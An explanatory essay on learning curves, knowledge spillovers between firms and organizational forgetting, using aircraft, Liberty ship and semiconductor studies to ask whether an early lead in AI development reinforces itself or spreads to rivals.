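# Learning by doing, knowledge spillovers and whether AI capability concentrates or spreads

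## What is learning by doing, and why does it matter who learns from whom?

Learning by doing is the improvement in cost or quality that comes from accumulated experience of producing or using something. Economists have measured it in goods such as aircraft, ships and memory chips. For artificial intelligence, it raises the question of whether an early lead in making and running AI reinforces itself. A developer with more customers and more training runs has experience that its rivals lack. If that experience makes its next model better or cheaper, the developer may win more customers and gain still more experience. This loop weakens if rivals learn the same lessons without doing the same work. Whether an early lead reinforces itself therefore depends on how fast experience improves the product and how much of what one firm learns reaches its competitors.

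### The learning curve

The first measurements of learning by doing came from airplane production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence, which looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. According to Geanakoplos's *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the labor needed for the Nth airframe was proportional to N to the power −1/3, so it fell by about 21% each time N doubled. Wright had little data. One of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production. But later researchers found that the same formula fit shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors quite well.

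The formula is

C = C1 · E^(−b)

where C is the cost of the current unit, C1 is the cost of the first, E is accumulated experience counted in units, and b sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of experience, equals 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling multiplies cost by 0.8. Three doublings therefore bring cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51% of where it started. It makes no difference whether the three doublings run from 1 unit to 8 or from 1,000 to 8,000, so a saving that takes seven extra units at the beginning takes 7,000 later on.

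Published learning rates are not always comparable, because some analysts apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit and others, following Wright, to the average cost of all units so far. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* gives an example using the average. With a learning rate of 10%, if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Units 11 to 20 therefore cost $80 each on average, so the cumulative average is higher than the factory's current cost per unit.

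The economist Kenneth Arrow turned the engineers' rule into a theory of growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971). The standard growth models of the time treated technical progress as a trend over time. Arrow called such projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and said they gave policymakers nothing to act on. In his model, knowledge is a by-product of economic activity. One piece of evidence was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years while output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year. That adds up to a gain of about a third, all of it from experience if Arrow read the case correctly. Arrow also concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones, which helps explain why his model measures experience by cumulative investment in new equipment.

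Arrow's model assumes that firms cannot keep their knowledge private and that it passes quickly from one firm to another (Groth 2016, *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*). This assumption matters a great deal for whether AI capability concentrates or spreads, because if it holds, experience makes everyone richer but gives nobody a lasting lead.

### Own experience and rivals' experience

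To drop that assumption, one has to split experience by who earned it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, did this for makers of memory chips. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's, with one fraction for rivals in the same country and another for rivals abroad. Merging the two fractions gives

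E = own output + s × rivals' output

where s is the spillover coefficient. At s = 0 nothing leaks, and a firm learns only from what it makes itself. At s = 1 a rival's unit teaches it as much as one of its own, which is Arrow's case.

Suppose a leader has made 8,000 units and its only rival 2,000, and that the learning rate is 20%. The cost gap between them then depends heavily on s:

| Spillover coefficient | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Follower's cost disadvantage |
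| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 56% |
| 1/3 | 8,667 | 4,667 | 22% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |

(The middle row is close to what Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips.)

When s is low, the leader can undercut the follower and still make money, and every sale it takes from the follower widens the gap in experience between them. This is why Irwin and Klenow say that learning that stays inside the firm promotes market concentration. When s is high, the follower gets most of what the leader learned at little cost to itself. The leader also has less reason to produce heavily early on, since part of the benefit goes to competitors.

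A lead can shrink even when s is low. If both firms in the top row of the table make another 10,000 units, the leader has 18,000 units of experience and the follower 12,000. The follower's cost disadvantage falls from 56% to 14%, even with no knowledge spillover. Each doubling of experience takes more units than the last, which by itself favors the firm that is behind. The lead reinforces itself only if the leader turns its lower cost into a larger share of later output. Whether this eventually leaves only one firm in the market depends on pricing, capacity and what buyers want, as well as on s.

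The parameter s measures how much experience passes between firms, but not how it passes. Irwin and Klenow mention joint ventures, engineers who change jobs and engineers who trade tips, but they could not separate these channels in their data. Some transfers are deliberate. During the Second World War, the aircraft makers Douglas and Vega built Boeing's B-17 bomber under license, and Boeing's main plant helped them get started. A leading firm can refuse to sell a license more easily than it can stop an engineer from resigning, so two industries with the same s today could react quite differently if the leader tried to stop sharing its knowledge.

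### Four causes, one falling line

All of this assumes that experience is what lowers cost. Economies of scale (lower unit cost from a larger current volume), research spending and general technical progress over time can all produce the same decline, and what a follower needs to catch up depends on the cause. If the cause is economies of scale, the follower needs the money to build a large plant and enough customers to buy its output. If it is a rival's research, the follower needs a research budget or access to the results. If it is general technical progress, the follower only has to wait. If it is experience, the follower has to accumulate its own or get it from someone who has it.

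Scale and experience are hard to separate in data, even though they are distinct in principle. *Learning by Doing* (2025) points out that two firms of the same size today may have very different histories. But cumulative output is current output added up over time, and in a growing industry both rise together. The explanations for their effects also overlap. Mishina finds that Wright's reasons for falling airplane costs (more proficient workers, fewer interruptions, more tooling) correspond almost perfectly to the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a large pin factory.

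Mishina got around this problem by studying a single factory, the Seattle plant where Boeing built the B-17. The five bombers it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. A simple learning curve fitted to these data gives a learning rate of 27.9%. Growing scale does not seem to explain the drop. Boeing had 96% of its wartime buildings and equipment in place by the end of 1942, and although it had planned them for 75 bombers a month, the plant delivered 362 in March 1944.

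The plant improved its flow of work without its individual workers becoming master craftsmen. Many of the experienced men had enlisted or become supervisors, and the plant reached its peak largely with women who had been in a factory for a year or two. An airframe spent about 1.5 months in the plant in late 1942 and about half a month in 1944, partly because better tooling made parts interchangeable and reduced rework at assembly. This kind of learning belongs to the organization more than to any one employee, so a rival would presumably find it hard to get by hiring a few people.

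The B-17 does not fit the simple formula cleanly either. When Boeing cut production in late 1944, labor per airframe rose again, to 21,357 hours in December. In the formula, cost can only fall, because experience never shrinks. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, show that output of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped steeply, but the labor needed per car kept falling. That is what one would expect if experience, not current volume, reduced the labor needed. They add that the B-17 pattern does not generalize across their much larger collection of wartime products.

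Research and other investment are harder to rule out. Jovanovic (1995) argues that much of what looks like learning by doing is the result of costly investments, such as training the workforce, which firms concentrate at the start of a new product's life. The benefits arrive later, while cumulative output is rising. The B-17 fits this explanation well. Boeing had made most of its 70,000 dies and jigs before mass production began, and the plant's tooling superintendent credited the tooling program with much of the fall in hours. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of the chemical industry in which cost tracked production experience most closely for products that had their own research projects.

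The same wartime data provide the best evidence for separating the effect of experience from that of the passage of time. Peacetime data have two problems. Lower prices raise sales, so falling costs may cause rising output rather than the reverse. And when output grows exponentially, experience and time increase together. If cumulative output doubles every year, a 20% learning rate and a 20% annual decline produce the same cost curve, and no statistical method can tell them apart. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is usually read as a trend over time, but *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2002) models it as a by-product of computer makers' experience.

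The war greatly reduced both problems. Battlefield needs drove demand, largely regardless of price. Production surged and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. Lafond and colleagues compiled 152 monthly series on labor productivity and cost figures for more than 500 military products. They attribute the decline in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend common to all products, and they report a similar split in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). The split varied a great deal between products. The half attributed to experience also includes the effect of any research that grew along with production, because the data could not separate the two. So for these goods, half is better read as an upper limit on the average contribution of learning by doing than as an estimate of it.

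It is hard to estimate a learning rate from the falling price of AI for the same reason it is hard with peacetime production data. Use of AI has grown steeply almost without a break, and over the same years developers have spent more on research, bought better chips and run larger operations, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

### Experience and concentration in AI

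Wright could count airframes. An AI developer gains experience in at least three forms, and no single count covers them.

One is data from users. Netflix, for example, uses what it knows about its viewers to judge which new shows would attract subscribers, and *Learning by Doing* notes that competitors lack that data. In AI, the counterpart might be a coding assistant that logs which of its suggestions programmers accept, so that the developer can train the next version on the log.

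Another is know-how from training and serving models. A team that has run a training job across thousands of chips knows which faults tend to recur and how to restart the job without losing days of work. This is the closest parallel to what happened in Boeing's plant.

The last is the use of AI systems to do AI research, as when a coding agent writes and runs the experiments that shape its successor. This is hard to classify as either learning by doing or research spending. The developer pays for the computing power, as with any research, but how much research the money buys depends on the quality of the model it has already built. Rivals can use the same tool if the developer sells access to it, but not if the developer keeps it in-house.

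The value of s may well differ among the three, since companies keep logs on their own servers while engineers change employers. The gains also tend to come as much from higher quality as from lower cost. The formula can still apply if C stands for the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

"Concentrated" is ambiguous too. It can refer to a developer's share of sales, its share of the world's AI computing power, or its lead in capability, measured in months until a follower matches it. A firm can be high on one measure and low on another. One firm could make half of all AI sales with a model that several rivals equal within weeks. Another could own more chips than anyone and rent most of them to competitors. A third could be a year ahead with a model that it uses only internally, and have no sales. Leads measured in months are also hard to compare over time, because how much a month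 matters depends on the pace of progress. If the whole field starts to improve twice as fast, a follower that stays six months behind faces a gap in capability about twice as wide.

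## How much do chipmakers learn from their own output, and how much from rivals'?

Economists have estimated the spillover coefficient for computer chips directly. Irwin and Klenow put it at about 0.3 for memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, put it at 0.14 for processors and other logic chips between 2004 and 2019. By these estimates, a firm learns between a seventh and a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. Both studies also estimate learning rates of 20% or slightly more. Neither had data on production costs, so the results depend heavily on how the economists inferred costs from prices.

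### What improves with practice

Most of what a chipmaker learns concerns yield, the share of chips that work. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90% of output can be defective, and with experience that figure can fall below 10%. If a factory's yield rises from 10% to 90% while it spends the same amount on each silicon wafer, it gets nine times as many working chips per wafer, and the cost of each falls by 89%. Engineers raise yield by using information from earlier production runs to fine-tune the process.

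There was already disagreement in the 1980s about how well this knowledge transfers between plants. IBM's engineers reported in 1982 that when one of the company's plants found a way to raise yield, the company's other production lines adopted it very quickly. A 1988 study of the Japanese industry argued that yield often depends on the conditions of a particular plant, so learning transfers only partly even within a company. Irwin and Klenow could not settle the question because they had no plant-level data.

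People in the industry usually quoted a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a Commerce Department study, which had used figures from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The number came from comparing average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. Such a comparison treats the whole industry as one learner, so it provides no information about s.

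### Memory chips, 1974–92

Irwin and Klenow needed output data for each firm to separate its own experience from its rivals'. They used quarterly shipments from the market research company Dataquest for 32 makers of DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. The data cover seven generations, from the 4K chip to the 16M, each with four times the capacity of the one before. On average, 18 firms made each generation. The data exclude companies such as IBM that produced memory only for their own use.

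Dataquest also had the average market price, but not the firms' costs. Irwin and Klenow inferred cost from price and market share by assuming Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, takes its rivals' output as given and sells at the common market price. Extra output pushes that price down, and the firm with the most sales loses the most from this. In the model, then, a firm keeps a large market share only if its costs are well below the price. The relation is

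cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

where 1.8 is the price elasticity of demand, meaning that buyers take about 1.8% more chips when the price falls by 1%. If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 18% of the market has an inferred cost of $9.00, and a firm with 9% has an inferred cost of $9.50.

Making a chip today lowers the firm's later costs, so the model subtracts the value of that future saving from the cost an accountant would report. A firm may therefore sensibly sell below its current cost to gain experience.

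Irwin and Klenow then estimated the learning rate and the domestic and foreign spillover coefficients that best fit the inferred costs. They did this separately for eight chips, one from each of seven generations plus a second version of the 16K chip. The learning rates range from 14% to 29% and average 20%. The domestic spillover coefficients average 0.28 and the foreign ones 0.32. For all eight chips, Irwin and Klenow rejected the hypothesis that firms learn only from their own output. For six of the eight, they also clearly rejected the hypothesis that firms learn as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own.

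The two spillover coefficients were similar, so Irwin and Klenow found no sign that firms learned more from domestic rivals than from foreign ones, although for two of the chips the data were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. This went against a common view at the time. Silicon Valley's engineers moved between neighboring companies, and Japan's state-owned telephone company, NTT, passed designs and production technology for two generations of memory chip to Japanese manufacturers at little cost. Both practices should have helped firms learn more from domestic rivals. Irwin and Klenow also tested the complaint that Japanese firms learned from foreigners while foreigners learned nothing from them, and rejected it for six of the eight chips. Japanese firms' learning curves were no steeper than other firms'.

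### Logic chips, 2004–2019

Goldberg and colleagues studied a different product, logic chips, and a different way of organizing production. Many companies that sell logic chips, such as Nvidia, are "fabless", meaning they design chips but own no factories. They order their chips from foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. The Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade association, asks its fabless members every quarter what they ordered and what they paid. Goldberg and colleagues had 17,089 responses, covering roughly a fifth of the wafers that fabless companies buy worldwide.

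As in the memory study, they inferred cost from prices and market shares, with an allowance for the value of experience. They defined a technology by the size of the wafer and the width of the lines on the chip, and they let a foundry learn from three sources:

experience = own output of the same technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same technology

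The 0.18 and 0.14 are estimates, and they come from the full version of the model. Goldberg and colleagues also ran two simpler versions, and the estimated learning rate changes a great deal between them:

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
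| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Chipmakers' estimated learning rate rises when the estimate also counts what they learn from other firms, because of the prices that followers charged. In 90-nanometer chips, Taiwan and Japan started first, at high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then declined only slowly. If only a foundry's own output counts, the Chinese foundries began with no experience and then doubled their cumulative output many times while their prices fell little, which lowers the estimated learning rate.

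Suppose a foundry enters after other countries have made a million wafers of the same technology, then increases its own total from 1,000 wafers to 8,000. If it learned only from its own output, its experience would double three times, and at a learning rate of 22% its cost should fall by more than half. If it also learns from foreign output, with each foreign wafer counting for 0.14 of its own (s = 0.14), its experience rises from 141,000 to 148,000, ignoring whatever the others add in the meantime. That is a rise of 5%, and the predicted fall in cost is less than 2%. We should therefore expect a fast learner that arrives late to start at a low price and reduce it very little as its own output grows.

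There are other reasons why a follower might be cheap. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages, and their allowance for permanent cost differences between countries would absorb a constant subsidy. They cannot rule out subsidies that are largest in the first years of production. However, every follower country in the 50–89-nanometer class also entered below the prices of Taiwan and Japan, so an explanation specific to China would not be enough. Poor quality does not look like the answer either: between 2005 and 2008, buyers reported yields above 75% on all their Chinese orders, against 89% of their Taiwanese ones. (China was mostly making older and easier chips, so I wouldn't read this as showing that its foundries were better.)

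Better equipment is harder to rule out as an explanation. Foundries everywhere buy from the same few suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, and a late entrant gets the improved version. Goldberg and colleagues allow for cost changes over time that affect all technologies equally, but not for equipment that improves for one technology in particular. They accept that their coefficient may partly reflect learning in general rather than learning by doing. Either way, a follower starts at a lower cost than the pioneers did, but if better equipment is the reason, the knowledge came from a supplier rather than a rival's factory.

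### Small coefficients and large totals

In both studies, a firm learns more from a unit of its own output than from a unit of a rival's. The ratio is over three to one in memory chips and about seven to one in logic chips. Both also note that a firm may still learn more from its rivals in total, because together they produce so much more than it does.

The earlier example had only two firms, a leader and a follower, so it left out what both learn from other firms. Suppose the world has made 1,000 units to date, of which the leader made 400, a follower 100 and a newcomer none.

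| | No spillovers, 20% learning rate | s = 0.3, 20% learning rate | Logic-chip estimates (s = 0.14, b = 0.36) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's experience | 400 | 580 | 484 |
| Follower's experience | 100 | 370 | 226 |
| Leader's cost advantage over follower | 36% | 13% | 24% |
| Newcomer's experience | 0 | 300 | 140 |
| Leader's cost advantage over newcomer | not defined | 19% | 36% |

With no spillovers, the leader has four times the follower's experience, as before, and its cost is 36% lower. At s = 0.3, the follower gains 0.3 × 900 = 270 units of experience from everyone else and the leader gains only 0.3 × 600 = 180, so the ratio of their experience drops from 4 to about 1.6. The leader's advantage is larger under the logic-chip estimates because less experience spills over to rivals and each doubling of experience cuts cost by slightly more.

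At s = 0.3, most of the follower's experience comes from other firms, while most of the leader's comes from its own output. More generally, rivals contribute more than half of a firm's experience if the firm's share of all output to date is below s / (1 + s). This threshold is 23% for s = 0.3 and 12% for s = 0.14. A typical memory chip was made by 18 firms, so the average share was under 6% and most firms were well below both thresholds.

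Taiwan made 56% of the wafers in the survey, and China made 10%. If cumulative output in each technology was split in the same proportions, spillovers from other countries' wafers added only about 11% to Taiwan's own experience but more than doubled China's. The finding that firms learn more from rivals' output than from their own therefore applies mostly to small producers. It also depends on there being many rivals. In an industry of three equal firms, rivals would contribute more than a firm's own output only if s exceeded 0.5, meaning that a rival's wafer added more than half as much to the firm's experience as one of its own. AI may also have only a few leading developers, in which case a spillover coefficient like the one for memory chips would erode a lead less than it did among 18 chipmakers.

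### From one chip to the next

All this concerns a single product. If a leader's experience also carries over to the next product, the leader starts ahead again. Studies of chipmaking conflict on whether it does carry over.

Irwin and Klenow found that little experience carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. When they let output of the previous generation count toward experience with the current one, it made an appreciable difference in only two of seven cases, the moves from the 4K chip to the 16K and from the 256K to the 1M. Consistent with this, seven firms that had made no earlier memory chips entered the market with the 64K chip, while five others left. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, firms had little time to profit from a cost advantage.

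Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. As with DRAM, firms learned mainly from their own output, and it did not seem to matter whether the rivals they learned from were domestic or foreign. But learning carried over from each generation of EPROMs to the next, unlike in DRAM, which Gruber suggests could explain how Intel kept its lead through several generations.

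Logic chips look more like EPROMs. The coefficient of 0.18 means that making a wafer in one technology gives a foundry about a fifth as much experience in a second technology as making a wafer in that second technology would. Goldberg and colleagues connect this with anecdotal accounts that TSMC's long experience with older chips made it easier to manufacture the newest ones, with lines below 3 nanometers.

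A coefficient of 0.18 can matter a lot at the start of a new technology, when nobody has any direct experience. If one foundry has made a million wafers using older technologies and a second has made 200,000, they begin with the equivalent of 180,000 and 36,000 wafers of the new one. With b at 0.36, the larger foundry's first wafers cost 44% less than the smaller one's. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that a wafer from a much older technology is as useful as one from the technology just before.

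In *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, Siebert (2010) used data on the 256K DRAM and found that each doubling of a firm's experience with the previous generation lowered its costs by 12.7%, while experience from two generations back had no effect. Each doubling of rivals' experience with the previous generation lowered the firm's costs by almost as much, 12.2%. If that is right, much of what carries over is available to every firm by the time the next chip arrives, so it helps the leader less than the 12.7% figure alone would suggest.

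An industry can also concentrate for reasons that have little to do with carry-over. The number of DRAM makers rose over the early generations and then fell. In *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, Siebert and Zulehner (2009) explain this by how market demand interacted with the cost of developing each new product.

### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest point in the memory-chip study is that it infers costs from market shares. If two firms have 20% and 5% of the market and the price is $10, their inferred costs are $8.89 and $9.72, a difference of 9%. If the larger firm also has four times the cumulative output, a 20% learning rate with no spillovers predicts a difference of 36%. Spillovers explain the smaller difference well, though the model also allows each firm a permanent cost advantage or handicap, which can explain part of it. So some of the evidence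 for spillovers probably comes from the assumption that firms selling at the same price have fairly similar costs.

The spillover estimates depend on the assumed elasticity of demand. When Irwin and Klenow lowered it from 1.8 to 1.4, the spillover coefficients fell to 0.19 at home and 0.23 abroad. When they raised it to 2.2, the coefficients rose to 0.35 and 0.40. The learning rate hardly changed. In the example above, the leader's advantage over the follower would be about 17% with the lower elasticity and about 11% with the higher one, so spillovers would still remove more than half of the advantage.

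A second assumption, about which cost experience lowers, may matter more. Irwin and Klenow first assumed that experience lowers a firm's current cost, which is the natural reading of learning by doing. The spillover estimates were then too imprecise to use (for the 256K chip, the coefficient was above 2, with a standard error above 3). They got precise estimates by assuming instead that experience lowers the forward-looking cost, which is current cost minus the value of future savings. They acknowledge that if the first version is true, their main results understate the learning rate and overstate the spillovers.

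Adding a time trend leaves the averages almost unchanged, with a learning rate of 18% and spillovers just below 0.3. But the learning rate for the 1M chip drops from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4M chip rises from 19% to 32%. The average of 20% is therefore much more reliable than the estimate for any single generation.

Another problem is that most DRAM makers sold two or more generations at once, so selling a lot of one chip reduced their own sales of the next. When Siebert (2002) accounted for this in *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle*, the estimated learning rate for the 64K chip fell from 51% to 28%. In the 2010 paper on the 256K chip, a similar adjustment raised the estimate from 11.7% to 20.9%.

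The two studies cover different chips and also treat competition differently. In 2002 Siebert estimated from the data how hard firms competed. Once the model allowed for several products, firms appeared to price close to cost, so inferred costs were higher and estimated learning was lower. In 2010 Siebert assumed Cournot competition throughout, and allowing for several products had the opposite effect on estimated learning. The safest conclusion is that learning rates estimated with this method can change by a factor of two when the model of competition changes.

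Neither paper found significant learning from rivals' output of the same generation, which challenges a coefficient of 0.3 more directly. Siebert suggests that firms need time to absorb what their competitors know. The models differ, since Siebert gives rivals' output its own learning curve instead of adding a fraction of it to the firm's experience. If spillovers arrive a generation late, the leader in the example keeps its full 36% advantage while the current chip sells and loses part of it on the next one.

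The logic-chip estimate changes little when Goldberg and colleagues vary their assumptions about competition, with s staying between 0.14 and 0.17 and the learning rate between 22% and 23%. But the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.058 implies a 95% range for s from about 0.02 to 0.25, so a foundry could learn as much from one unit of its own output as from anywhere between 4 and about 40 units of a rival's. The leader's advantage over the follower falls from 36% at the low end of that range for s to 17% at the high end.

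The survey also records each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as a single firm. Anything two foundries in the same country learn from each other counts as own experience, while knowledge a company passes between its factories in different countries counts as a spillover. Strictly, then, 0.14 measures spillovers between countries rather than firms, though the distinction matters less for Taiwan and China, which each have one dominant foundry.

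Neither the memory-chip study nor the logic-chip study could establish how the knowledge travels. Irwin and Klenow checked whether partners in joint ventures learned more from each other than unconnected firms did. They found no difference, though the results were imprecise. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and equipment makers carry the knowledge. A fabless company that has worked out a design with one foundry can take what it learned to another, and ASML can use an improvement it developed with TSMC in its work with TSMC's competitors. Licensing, foreign investment and hiring engineers could produce the same pattern in prices.

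Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China has struggled to reach the frontier, despite policies much like those of its Asian neighbors, because it has had poorer access to that technology. Yet Chinese foundries entered the market for 90-nanometer chips at prices well below those of the pioneers. A single value of s averages over technologies that leading firms were willing to share and those they were not, and it may be too high for the most advanced chips.

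## Does production experience last, and does it carry over to the next model?

The learning curves used so far treat experience as permanent, so a chip made ten years ago lowers today's cost as much as one made last month. If that is wrong, an early lead loses value even when rivals learn nothing from the leader. Economists call a firm's loss of accumulated experience organizational forgetting. It can happen when trained workers leave or a plant stands idle. One influential estimate is that Lockheed lost 39% of its experience with an airliner every year. Later estimates for ships and aircraft are much lower, possibly zero.

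### Lockheed's TriStar

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed supplied records of the direct labor hours for each plane, which are complete for 238 of the 250 planes. They exclude labor on large parts, such as the wings, that subcontractors made. Annual output varied between 4 and 42 planes, because air travel was volatile in the 1970s and the TriStar had a very similar competitor, the DC-10. This variation makes the data unusually informative, because when output is smooth, as in most military programs, a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting can fit as well as a rate of 25% with some forgetting.

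For the first 112 planes, the hours needed to build each one fell along an ordinary learning curve, with a learning rate of 30%. Plane 112 took about 226,000 hours, a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours then rose to another peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Cumulative output had grown by 62% since plane 112, so on the simple curve hours would have fallen by about 22%.

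Benkard checked several other explanations for the rise in hours per plane. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but the strike affected only a few planes, and hours peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered. Adding the current production rate to the learning curve, to allow for economies of scale, explained little.

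Benkard's own explanation changes the definition of experience:

experience this month = k × experience last month + planes completed last month

where k is the share of experience that survives a month. At k = 1 this is the standard learning curve. The estimate for the TriStar is 0.96, with a standard error of only 0.003. Over twelve months that leaves 0.96^12, or 61%.

In this model, cost can rise even while the factory keeps producing. A firm whose experience is worth 60 planes forgets 2.4 planes' worth each month. If it builds fewer than about 29 a year, its experience shrinks and the next plane takes more labor than the last. The estimated learning rate is also higher than before, at 36%, but this doesn't mean that costs fell faster. The rate measures the saving from each doubling of experience. Because the firm keeps forgetting, doubling its experience takes more planes, and may be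 impossible at the current rate of production.

Benkard attributes this seemingly high loss of experience, 39% a year, mostly to turnover, which a union contract amplified. Lockheed had to fill vacancies from within where it could, and in a layoff senior workers could displace junior ones, who displaced others in turn. One opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn, so the company could lose experience even if no worker forgot anything.

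In 1978 Lockheed added a new version of its TriStar, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. It built both versions in the same plants with many of the same workers. Even so, Benkard estimates that experience building one version counted only 70% as much toward building the other. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labor than another standard TriStar would have. Building the two side by side in equal numbers would have kept labor hours per plane about 11% higher than building the same total in a single version. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit on what would carry over to a wholly different aircraft.

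The new version makes the forgetting estimate less certain than its standard error implies. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over between versions, estimated retention fell from 61% a year to 55%, because forgetting had to account for some of the extra labor the -500 required. A model with no forgetting, in which labor hours step up once Lockheed is building both versions, fits the data almost as well overall. Benkard rejects it because hours began rising before the -500 was introduced, and the -500 itself then took more and more labor for about two years while output was growing.

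### Shipyards and strikes

The earlier evidence for forgetting came from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of which American yards built more than 2,500 during the Second World War. According to the literature review in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017), Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that only about 3% of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year remained at the end.

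*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) rebuilt the data from original documents in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what each yard was making. It found far smaller rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a post by the blogger kingcnut, quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo that puts Thompson's figure at 3–6% a month. That range would include Benkard's 4%, and compounds to a loss of 31–52% a year. Both could be accurate if the estimates are imprecise, but Thompson's own summary is the safer guide.

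Thompson (2001) had already shown, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, that the estimated learning rate for the same shipyards changes once the analysis includes their investment in equipment, and that the yards achieved some of their productivity gain by building worse ships. Anyone who models productivity using experience alone will attribute both effects to learning or forgetting.

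Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) make the same objection to the TriStar estimate in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes their two tests.

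Costs on the MD-80 and TriStar lines rose slightly just before and after strikes, then quickly returned to their usual level. A model of MD-80 costs included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of aircraft already in service, since an airline with a grounded plane may demand parts from an unfinished one. The model tracked actual costs closely, including a period when they rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. The TriStar analysis had to use a proxy for parts shortages. Adding it reduced the role of forgetting but did not eliminate it.

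The parts-shortage test is the more damaging one because Benkard's best evidence for forgetting is that hours kept rising while output recovered, which is also when a manufacturer is likely to run short of parts. Benkard tested whether speeding up production itself raised costs and found no effect once the model allowed for forgetting, but had no measure of shortages.

The strike test is weaker, because Benkard's model doesn't predict a large effect either. It predicts that a plant in steady production that stopped for three months would lose 12% of its experience, and hours per plane would rise by about 8%. A year after the restart, they would still be about 5% above normal. A quick return to normal counts against the model, but a strike mostly tests what happens when workers stop and return to the same jobs.

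### Workers, products and plants

Layoffs differ from strikes because many of the workers never return. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their staff to show that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills. If the same split held at Lockheed, a strike with no turnover would cause only a third of the forgetting, and three idle months would raise hours by less than 3%. That is consistent with both a slight rise after a strike and a large loss over years of layoffs and reassignments. Ambulance work differs from aircraft production, so this shows only that the two findings can be compatible.

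How long experience lasts also depends on where the knowledge is held. Bongers cites a study by Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) of a car plant where workers were an important channel for learning but did not hold most of what the plant had learned. If the knowledge is in procedures and equipment, as it largely was at Boeing's wartime plant, a company can replace its workers without starting again. On the TriStar, workers held more of the knowledge. They spent up to four weeks on a single assembly and repeated some tasks only rarely.

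A change of product can also look like forgetting. If a shipyard switches to an unfamiliar vessel, its hours per ship will rise, and an analyst who doesn't know about the switch may conclude that the yard has forgotten how to build ships, when in fact its experience is specific to the old design. For a firm that wants to use its lead in the next product, though, experience that doesn't transfer may be as damaging as forgetting.

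A retention rate of 61% a year is therefore best treated as the low end for a labor-intensive firm with heavy turnover. A firm that keeps its staff and continues making the same product could lose almost none of its production experience.

### Three fighters from one airframe

Bongers studies the cost of product variety using the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin makes in three versions. The versions share a basic airframe and an assembly line, but one can land vertically and another has larger wings for use on aircraft carriers. Bongers compared the standard version, the F-35A, with two older fighters, using what the US government paid for each plane, excluding research and development. The learning rate was about 14% for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, 15% for the F-22A Raptor and 9% for the F-35A.

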